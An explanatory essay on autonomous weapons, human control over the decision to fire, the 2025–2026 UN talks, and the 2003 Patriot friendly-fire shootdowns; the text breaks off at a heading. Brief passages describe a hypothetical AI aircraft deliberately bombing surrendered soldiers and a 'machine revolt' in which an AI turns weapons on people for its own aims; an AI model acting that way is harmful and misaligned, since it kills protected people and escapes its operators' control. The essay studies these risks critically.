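# Killer robots and the human operator's final command

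## What an autonomous weapon is, and where people stand in the decision to fire

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons are popularly called "killer robots", but they are defined by what they do and need not look like metal soldiers. They include flying munitions, ships' guns and gun turrets on fixed posts, and several armed forces already own them. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a human being should always give the final command, meaning the last human act without which a given attack would not happen, and about how much harm that command prevents. One view holds that people who misjudge, or who mean to kill unlawfully, are a likelier source of harm than the machine revolts made famous by films.

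### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, and software can perform some of them while people do the rest. For targets that appear at short notice, the military sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Planned strikes follow a longer sequence, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Political leaders first decide which kinds of target their forces may consider. Staff then locate candidates, build a file on each, test the intelligence behind it and decide whether the candidate is a lawful target. Just before the strike, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one in the file. Most of this process can be summarized in six steps: find, identify, select, decide, fire, assess.

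In an imagined case, a drone crew has orders to destroy a mobile rocket launcher somewhere in a farming valley. The drone carries a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises vehicles.

With a person *in the loop*, someone must approve each attack, so nobody is killed if that person does nothing. The drone circles, and its software draws boxes around three warm, truck-sized shapes (find). It labels one of them a launcher (identify). The operator studies the picture, agrees, and marks that truck (select). A farmhouse is forty metres away, so she waits for a tractor to leave the yard before giving the order (decide). The drone dives, steering itself onto the truck she marked (fire). A second drone films the wreck (assess).

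With a person *on the loop*, the software finds, identifies and selects the truck by itself, and the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The operator has a screen, a ten-second countdown and an abort button. She may do almost as well as before if she is watching only this drone over a good radio link. But if she is watching six drones, or the enemy is jamming the radio, the ten seconds can pass with no one looking, and the drone will attack.

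With people *out of the loop*, no one can step in after launch. Before launching the drone, the crew draws a box on a map, loads a description of what a launcher looks like, sets how close a match the software needs, and adds a time limit of one hour. The drone then finds, identifies and selects the target, and the "decide" step is reduced to checking whether a picture matches the description closely enough. The crew may learn the result by seeing smoke, or may never learn it.

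Suppose a family car pulls up beside the truck a minute before the attack. The in-the-loop operator can see it and hold off, and the on-the-loop operator can stop the attack if she notices the car in time. The out-of-the-loop crew can do nothing, and the family survives only if someone wrote software that recognises the car and calls off the attack. This illustrates the point in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where.

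All three strikes have a final command. In the first, it is the order to attack this truck. In the other two, it is the launch, because the attack needs no human act after that, although the operator with the abort button can still prevent it. The commands differ mainly in what the people giving them knew at the time. The in-the-loop operator knew which truck would be attacked, where and when, while the crews who launched the other two drones knew only the valley and the type of vehicle.

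### Names for the weapons

The in-the-loop drone is a semi-autonomous weapon because it attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may steer itself to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, puts certain "fire and forget" missiles in this group, since they home in by themselves on a target that a person has selected. The other two drones are autonomous weapons.

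The literature uses these labels inconsistently. The primer equates "semi-autonomous" with a human in the loop. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses the same word for a human on the loop, and gives as an example a rifle that times its own shot at a target its owner has chosen. *Warfare* also considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area and that a commander can switch on and off. Despite the off switch, the entry classes the gun as an out-of-the-loop weapon, because it selects and engages targets by itself, far faster than a person can watch and react. That seems right for a gun this fast, since an operator who cannot abort in time has no more control than a crew with no radio link. Whether a human is on or out of the loop then depends on time and attention as much as on how the weapon is wired.

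A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve and does not fire. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and can pick out tanks in live video or sift phone calls and radio traffic. In the valley, such a system might give the operator a scored list of forty suspected launchers, and an ordinary aircraft could then drop ordinary bombs on those the operator approved. A person approves every strike, so there is a human in the loop by definition, but the software has done the finding, most of the identifying and a good part of the selecting. Wood and colleagues record the common objection that such tools feed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should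 raise doubt.

### Automatic weapons before AI

Automated weapons are much older than the current debate, and they do not need AI. Some definitions of an autonomous weapon are broad enough to include the sea mine, which explodes when a ship triggers it, regardless of who is aboard.

Radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles seconds before they reach a ship date from the 1970s. The US Navy's version is the Phalanx. People set the criteria for what counts as a threat, and in automatic mode the gun detects and fires at targets that meet them without further approval. It has this mode because a missile flying at about the speed of sound covers five kilometres in roughly fifteen seconds, which leaves a sailor hardly any time to notice it, check it and approve a shot. Russia's Arena and Israel's Trophy protect tanks in a similar way, and Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets.

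Those defences fire mostly at incoming munitions, but the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, is designed to target people. The South Korean government began funding it in 2003 to take over guard duty along the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the country from North Korea. Samsung Techwin and Korea University led the work and had prototypes by 2006. The gun's cameras can detect a person up to about four kilometres away by day and two by night. Its software is programmed to treat anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, and uses voice recognition to check for a spoken access code. If the person doesn't give the correct code, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a heavier weapon such as a light machine gun. A soldier can override the system and talk to the intruder through a built-in microphone. Some units have reportedly gone to the border, but the programme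 is secret and nobody outside it knows how many.

Whether the SGR-A1 can fire without that soldier is still disputed. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University concluded that the gun had both a manual mode and a fully automatic one. Huh Kwang-hak, a spokesman for Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. The two accounts may differ only by a software setting, and an outsider cannot tell which is correct by looking at the gun.

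### Why states disagree about the definition

The definition of an autonomous weapon could determine whose weapons a future ban or restriction would cover. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, the most common definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive and is based on two verbs, "select" and "engage."

The main international talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts under the CCW adopted a report containing a "characterization" of a lethal autonomous weapon. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and without intervention by its human operator. In *Characterizing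 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls this wording a mixed success that leaves key questions open.

One dispute over the definition concerned the verb "identify", which the drafters removed in May 2025 and restored that December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, listed it among the most debated issues of one week's meetings. The extra verb can create a loophole. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when the machine performs all three functions, a government could give a soldier a token part in identifying targets and claim that the definition doesn't cover the weapon.

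A second dispute was over whether the characterization should depend on a system's capability or its purpose. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record, before the report was adopted, that the wording depends on what a system is capable of doing. Some delegations had proposed considering what it was designed to do, but the group did not take that up. An SGR-A1 with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count, even if its owners always kept a soldier at the controls. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The valley drone would fall within the characterization if it were ordered to destroy any launchers in the valley, but not if it were ordered to destroy the five launchers at a certain crossroads.

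Networks make the limits of the definition even less clear. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text uses the looser "operating together". The EJIL: Talk! article points out that in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, in combinations that nobody can fix in advance. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need legal review as part of one. The talks centre on weapons such as the drone that picks which truck to attack. The definition excludes decision-support systems, such as software that lists forty trucks for an officer. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the group's draft wording would not cover them.

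The consensus is also weaker than it sounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the group in August that the draft characterization was workable and that states must not weaken or narrow it (ICRC 2026 working paper). Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the characterization is only descriptive and that the text creates no new legal obligations.

### What the law asks of an attacker

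Autonomous weapons are already subject to international humanitarian law, the law of war, and three of its duties matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their attacks only at the military side. *Proportionality* requires them to hold back, even against a lawful target, if they expect civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. *Precautions* requires them to do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking that the target is what they think it is. In the valley, distinction means determining whether the truck is a launcher or, in an example of Sari's, an ice-cream van. Proportionality applies to the farmhouse, and waiting for the tractor to leave is a precaution.

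The Lieber Institute article divides the duty to check a target into four parts: gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirm that this particular object is of that kind. A lawyer can do the third part a month ahead, but the fourth has to wait until there is an object to examine. For example, the crew of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, picks up radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match, or aborts if the radar goes silent. People decided beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets and built the signal library, but the weapon selects the particular radar to attack. A matching signal does not show whether there are houses next to the antenna.

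Lawyers disagree about whether a person can make the full legal judgment when activating the weapon. The Red Cross holds that only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful. It says that because nobody can intervene later, they must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, across its whole area and running time, will be lawful. It therefore calls for strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari objects that at activation there is nothing yet to check, so part of the duty falls to the machine or goes undone. A designer then has three options. The weapon can hand control back to a person before it fires, but this loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. It can make the judgment itself, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain. Or it can break off whenever civilians or their property might come to harm,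 which makes it much less useful.

Sari has the stronger case on timing, but the two positions are closer in practice than they appear. As long as software cannot weigh the harm to a farmhouse against the military value of destroying a launcher, a crew that wants to stay within the law has to either launch where it has good reason to expect no farmhouses or use a weapon that aborts the attack when its sensors detect one. The first option is close to the limits the Red Cross wants.

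### Four routes to harm

Suppose the drone hits the family car. The wreck alone will not show what went wrong, and there are four quite different possibilities.

The first is *malfunction*, in which the weapon does something that neither its makers nor its users intended, as when a faulty seeker locks onto the car. In *human error*, people meant to act lawfully but misjudged or failed to check. The crew might have drawn the box from an old map that left out a village, or the operator might have approved the truck as a target after a glance. In *misuse*, people use a working weapon for an unlawful end, as when the crew deliberately uses the drone to kill the family. In *machine revolt*, the scenario of the *Terminator* films, an AI system turns weapons on people to pursue its own aims.

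A human final command guards against malfunction, error and misuse to very different degrees. A person with a clear picture and enough time can catch a malfunction or someone else's mistake, but she is no safeguard against misuse if she is the one who intends it. Malfunction and error also often overlap. If the software mistakes ice-cream vans for launchers because its developers never showed it an ice-cream van, the machine has failed, but so has whoever skipped the test that would have exposed the gap. An honest account of a resulting death would include both causes.

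### How the campaign began

The campaign against these weapons began in 2009, when the academics Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits on robot weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. It gave the debate new force and sorted weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to call for a ban before the weapons came into use. Pakistan backed the call the following month. By 2014 states were discussing the subject under the CCW, where much of the argument came to centre on "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its effects.

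## The demand for meaningful human control at the United Nations

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. The British government had told Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. In April 2013 Article 36 asked what that promise meant, and urged the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over each individual attack. Richard Moyes, a founder of the group, and the political scientist Heather Roff explained the reasoning three years later. Almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control, but a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, without understanding what is happening, does not substantially control the attack either.

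A final command is therefore not enough. The person who gives it also needs some grasp of what will follow, and *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes why this is difficult with autonomous weapons. The weapon's sensors collect data, its software analyses the data, and it applies force when the data match a pattern called the "target profile", all without human engagement. For the out-of-the-loop drone in the farming valley, the profile is roughly "a warm, truck-sized object with the outline of a launcher". A cattle lorry with a long pipe on its roof might also fit the profile, and the drone would then attack it on the crew's authority.

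### Five questions about an attack

Lists of what meaningful control requires differ in length and wording, but five elements recur. As questions to ask about any attack, they are:

1. What did the person giving the final command know about the target and its surroundings?
2. Did that person understand the weapon, including the kinds of mistake it makes?
3. Did anyone have the time and the means to stop the attack or change it?
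4. What limits had people set on the type of target, the area and the duration?
5. Who answers for the result?

An operator who watches one drone over a good radio link and approves a strike on one truck does well on all five, provided she is trained on the software. An operator with six drones and a ten-second countdown may not have time to use the abort button. A crew that cannot intervene after launch depends almost entirely on the limits it set beforehand.

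One element of human control can partly make up for the lack of another. A sailor in charge of a Phalanx gun has hardly any time to judge an incoming missile, but the gun fires at fast objects heading for the ship, and few other things over open sea fit that description. A gun that fired as readily in a farming valley would be dangerous. Much of the diplomatic dispute is about how far limits set in advance can replace a person who can intervene.

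These elements, like the final command itself, are a poor safeguard against misuse. An operator who intends to murder the family in the car could answer the first four questions well, and being held accountable for the deaths would deter her only if she feared punishment.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined "meaningful human control" more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if they act from a capacity that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to people and machines working together, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

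*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose the crew in the valley wants to spare civilians, and the family car pulls up beside the launcher. A drone whose software recognises only trucks will attack as if the car weren't there. Tracking fails, even though a person launched the drone, because the fact that matters most to the crew doesn't affect what the drone does. A drone that breaks off whenever another vehicle comes within fifty metres tracks the crew's reason better, even with nobody watching. Now suppose that the manufacturer changed the recognition software overnight and the crew launched without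 knowing. Tracing fails, because the engineers who understood the software didn't know the valley and the crew didn't understand the software, so no one person understood what the drone would do there.

On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An operator who approves every box on her screen after a glance adds nothing to tracking, while careful engineers and planners might achieve tracking without her. But some of the relevant reasons are hard for a machine to respond to. Current software cannot weigh the harm to a farmhouse against the value of destroying a launcher, so for now tracking requires either a person at the moment of attack or use of the weapon only where that question is unlikely to arise. It is also hard to prove in advance that a drone would respond properly to a situation no tester thought of.

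### The case for the demand

The oldest argument appeals to dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a decision to kill should come from a human being who can grasp what a death means and might choose mercy. On this view, a machine that kills when sensor data match a profile treats the victim as data. Sceptics answer that an artillery shell shows no mercy either, and that soldiers who fire at a distant muzzle flash hardly consider the person behind it. Defenders reply that someone at least decided to shell that place, and that most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who is sympathetic to the campaign, advised it in 2019 not to rely on dignity alone. That seems sound, since the argument doesn't show that autonomous weapons would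 kill more people, or different ones. But the argument does explain why so many people accept a gun that shoots down missiles and object to one that shoots at sentries.

Robert Sparrow, one of the founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, described a *responsibility gap* in his paper *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A human pilot who did this would have committed a war crime and could be tried for it. Sparrow considered who could be blamed when an AI did it. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and the more independently it chooses, the less its choices reflect their intentions. The commanding officer accepted a risk, but it seems unfair to punish him for a choice he could neither predict nor control. Punishing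 the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The argument is strongest for machines much more independent than today's. The valley drone has no intentions, and a commander who launches it over villages without knowing what it will hit is reckless in the ordinary sense. Criminal law still leaves a gap, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so there may be nobody to convict after a genuine accident. The same is already true of accidents with ordinary bombs. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime.

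In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told governments that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. An army can always name an officer to take the blame, but punishing her will not make the next attack safer if she had no time to decide, no information about the target and no idea how the software worked.

The argument from predictability is more practical. The Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to obey the law of war because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. Anews notes that AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee or explain. Suppose tests show that the valley drone identifies launchers correctly 95 times in 100. The crew then knows roughly how often the drone will err, but not which truck it will get wrong, and its accuracy may fall sharply once the enemy starts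 hiding launchers under hay.

Supporters of the weapons reply that frightened, tired soldiers are unpredictable too, and that a machine with a lower error rate would save lives. This would be a powerful objection if such a machine existed. Showing that it does would require error rates from real combat, for people and machines attacking similar targets in similar places. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison, because public information often doesn't even show how much people were involved in a given attack.

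### Vague words, existing law and crowded chains of command

Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful human control" is vague. By 2025 the expert group under the CCW had moved to a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but its chair was still asking governments what that meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, and which features of the context should determine how much control people need, and when. If indirect control were accepted, launching the out-of-the-loop drone would count as control, provided the context was right.

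One reply to the objection that "meaningful" is too vague is that the law of war already uses open-ended terms. It requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" civilian harm, and lawyers have given those words content over time. The comparison works only if every government must meet the same standard. If each government decides for itself what control its weapons need, no outsider could show that it fell short. Specific measures are less vulnerable to the objection, because an investigator can check whether a drone had a time limit and a perimeter without first defining "meaningful".

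A related worry is that the demand sets a stricter standard for new weapons than for old ones. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, analysts at a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2015 that soldiers have long used weapons with poor information and little power to correct them. An artillery crew firing over a hill may not see what it hits, and cannot call back a shell. This is a good reason not to treat every past attack as a model of control. But someone chose where the shell would land, while nobody has chosen where the valley drone will strike.

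Russia argues that existing law is enough. Its delegate told a UN planning meeting in September 2026 that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages under humanitarian law. He agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted states to choose its forms and methods. Austria's delegate replied that without common rules there would be a great many national interpretations, which would undermine the law. The UN's automatic transcript of the meeting is titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's argument is stronger. Russia and the Red Cross both accept that the law of war applies in full, but lawyers still disagree about whether a crew can do all the checking at launch, and a new rule could settle that question where restating existing law will not.

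People who plan air strikes have a different objection, that the demand is modelled on a lone operator pressing a button. A planned strike involves many people, from the analysts who locate the target to a pilot who may release the bomb through cloud onto coordinates, and none of them controls the attack alone. The draft rules came to reflect this. In a UN transcript, the chair explains that the personnel who exercise control over a system may not be the same as those in the broader chain of command.

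Advocates can accept all of this and still insist that someone in the chain perform each task. The task most at risk of being skipped is the last-minute check on the particular object, which nobody can do in advance. In a long chain, each person can also easily assume that someone else has checked, and people who review a machine's suggestions often defer to them.

### What the Red Cross and the campaign want

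The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those designed or used to target people directly, and restrict all others. Its working paper of August 2026 proposes, among other limits, that armed forces use these other weapons only against "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks and radars. This would exclude a farmhouse that has become a lawful target because soldiers set up a mortar in it. Such a farmhouse looks like any other, so a machine would have to work out what people were doing inside.

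The ban on targeting people has a similar logic. A launcher remains a military object until it is destroyed, but a soldier becomes protected as soon as he surrenders or collapses from a wound. A farmer carrying a shotgun to scare off crows is also protected. Software would need to identify such intentions and injuries from a camera image. The Red Cross proposal would make it illegal for an SGR-A1 sentry gun to fire at intruders by itself, because the gun targets people directly. A Harpy diving on a radar could remain legal within limits, even though the radar's crew might die, because its direct target is the radar.

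Stop Killer Robots proposes nearly the same rules. According to Anews, the campaign wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office also warns that unless governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them. A treaty might make the finished weapons harder to buy, though it would not stop a gang from fitting recognition software to a cheap drone.

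Before the November conference, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch jointly asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports.

### The draft rules and what fell out of them

The expert group spent thirty days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a "rolling text", a working draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The group's mandate was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments could discuss the contents of a treaty without conceding that there would be one.

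The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows what the group had provisionally accepted before the final negotiations. Its characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon is close to the one the group adopted in September, with an added clause that a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target. Under this clause, the crew that loads a launcher's description into the valley drone cannot claim to have selected the truck.

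The December draft then has two tiers. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and of those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. It also forbids attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, but not attacks on soldiers, so it lacks the Red Cross's ban on targeting people. All other autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures including these:

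- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- safeguards so that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
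- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The draft also asks states to test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators, give them controls they can understand and reduce automation bias. It says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

Most of the five questions have a counterpart in that list. The draft is weakest on the time and means to intervene. Its measure on deactivation uses the words "and/or", so a drone that nobody can recall would satisfy it by disabling itself after an hour. The draft would therefore allow a weapon with people out of the loop, as long as they had confined it tightly enough. It does not contain the word "meaningful". The final session's agenda, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), includes a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

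That session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and into the following night. On its second day, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to keep the measures and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The wording instead became "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Using "control" without an adjective leaves more room to argue that an automatic cut-off is a form of control.

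On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, in the December draft, told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a meeting transcript, records his explanation that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called what remained a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package.

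Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further deletions from the final report and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening it. The report no longer mentions ethics or the weapons' design and development. Its scope shrank from all international law to humanitarian law alone, which leaves out human rights law. The words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability also disappeared. Mexico had earlier called predictability, explainability and traceability crucial foundations for meaningful human control, according to a UN transcript.

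The cut to design and development may matter most in practice, because engineers decide whether an operator has an abort button, how long the countdown lasts and what the software can recognise before she sits down at the screen. Some of the text on the subject remained, however. The following week, the chair told governments that the adopted measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

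Washington had sought flexibility on the passages about human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its own military directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than what campaigners want. Türkiye's view that the text creates no new legal obligations also applies to the new phrase, "control and human judgment", and weakens it considerably, because the law would remain as it was before the talks. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate adds that the phrase does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This point is hardly controversial, since even the Red Cross would allow some weapons that nobody can call back.

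### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that most countries supported work towards a new treaty.

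The size of the majority depends on how support is measured. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that the Red Cross read as calling for the negotiation of an instrument. It is easier for a government to vote for a resolution than to accept limits on its own arsenal, so probably fewer than 163 would sign a strict treaty.

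None of this was enough to secure a decision at the conference, because the CCW decides by consensus and any party can block a decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents, chiefly because they did not want the future instrument to be binding. Russia's stated reason was that existing law is sufficient, and Reuters reports that both Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines. Advocacy groups cited by CNA explain the opposition more bluntly, saying that the leading developers of these weapons do not want to be restricted.

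Delegates reached a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegates had objected to the verb "negotiate", so the mandate uses a softer one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the verb as "develop", while CNA reports it as "elaborate". The mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one option, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

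Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Optimists can point out that the new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered only its elements. But the mandate's wording has changed more than the voting rule, and the three governments that resisted binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

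Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia told the September planning meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could include the ban on targeting people and restore the word "meaningful", but Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

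## Operators and automatic warnings: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

Air-defence crews were deciding whether to believe a machine's warnings long before diplomats began to argue over "control and human judgment". During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Human operators were at the controls both times, and investigators later described what the operators saw, what they could check and how long they had.

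A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human only on the loop. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where there are many other objects in the sky, and the army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

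That changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The army was delighted with the results and came to rely on it. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 in the morning, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) recounts that a symbol on the crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for them.

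The crew's one quick check was to send a coded radio signal, which the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment on friendly aircraft answers. They sent it and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

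The British inquiry found that the symbol appeared because the computer's criteria, which covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. It attributed the radio silence to a fault in the Tornado's IFF, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. A power failure might have prevented that reply too, but the inquiry still judged that the missing code made the accident more likely.

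The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working alone. With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as a friendly one with broken IFF.

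Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado as well, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The crews followed their rules of engagement. The people who wrote the criteria, planned the flight routes and shipped the radios had already made most of the errors that killed the airmen.

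### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. In theory, this put a human back in the loop, since no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile and concluded it was heading for them. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises the military's findings, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

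In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The supposed ballistic missile was a false track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The interceptor activated its seeker to look for the missile, found an F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns.

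According to the military's summary, the operators mistook White's jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account differs on both points. *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of military software accidents, may explain the first difference. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report did not confirm the first, because the two radars had created the error together.

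The second difference matters more for the idea of a final command. If Hawley is right, the last person to act before the shot did not realise that their action would cause it. An army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, a criticism Hawley considered hindsight. The military eventually announced that it would discipline nobody.

### Thousands of friendly aircraft for every missile

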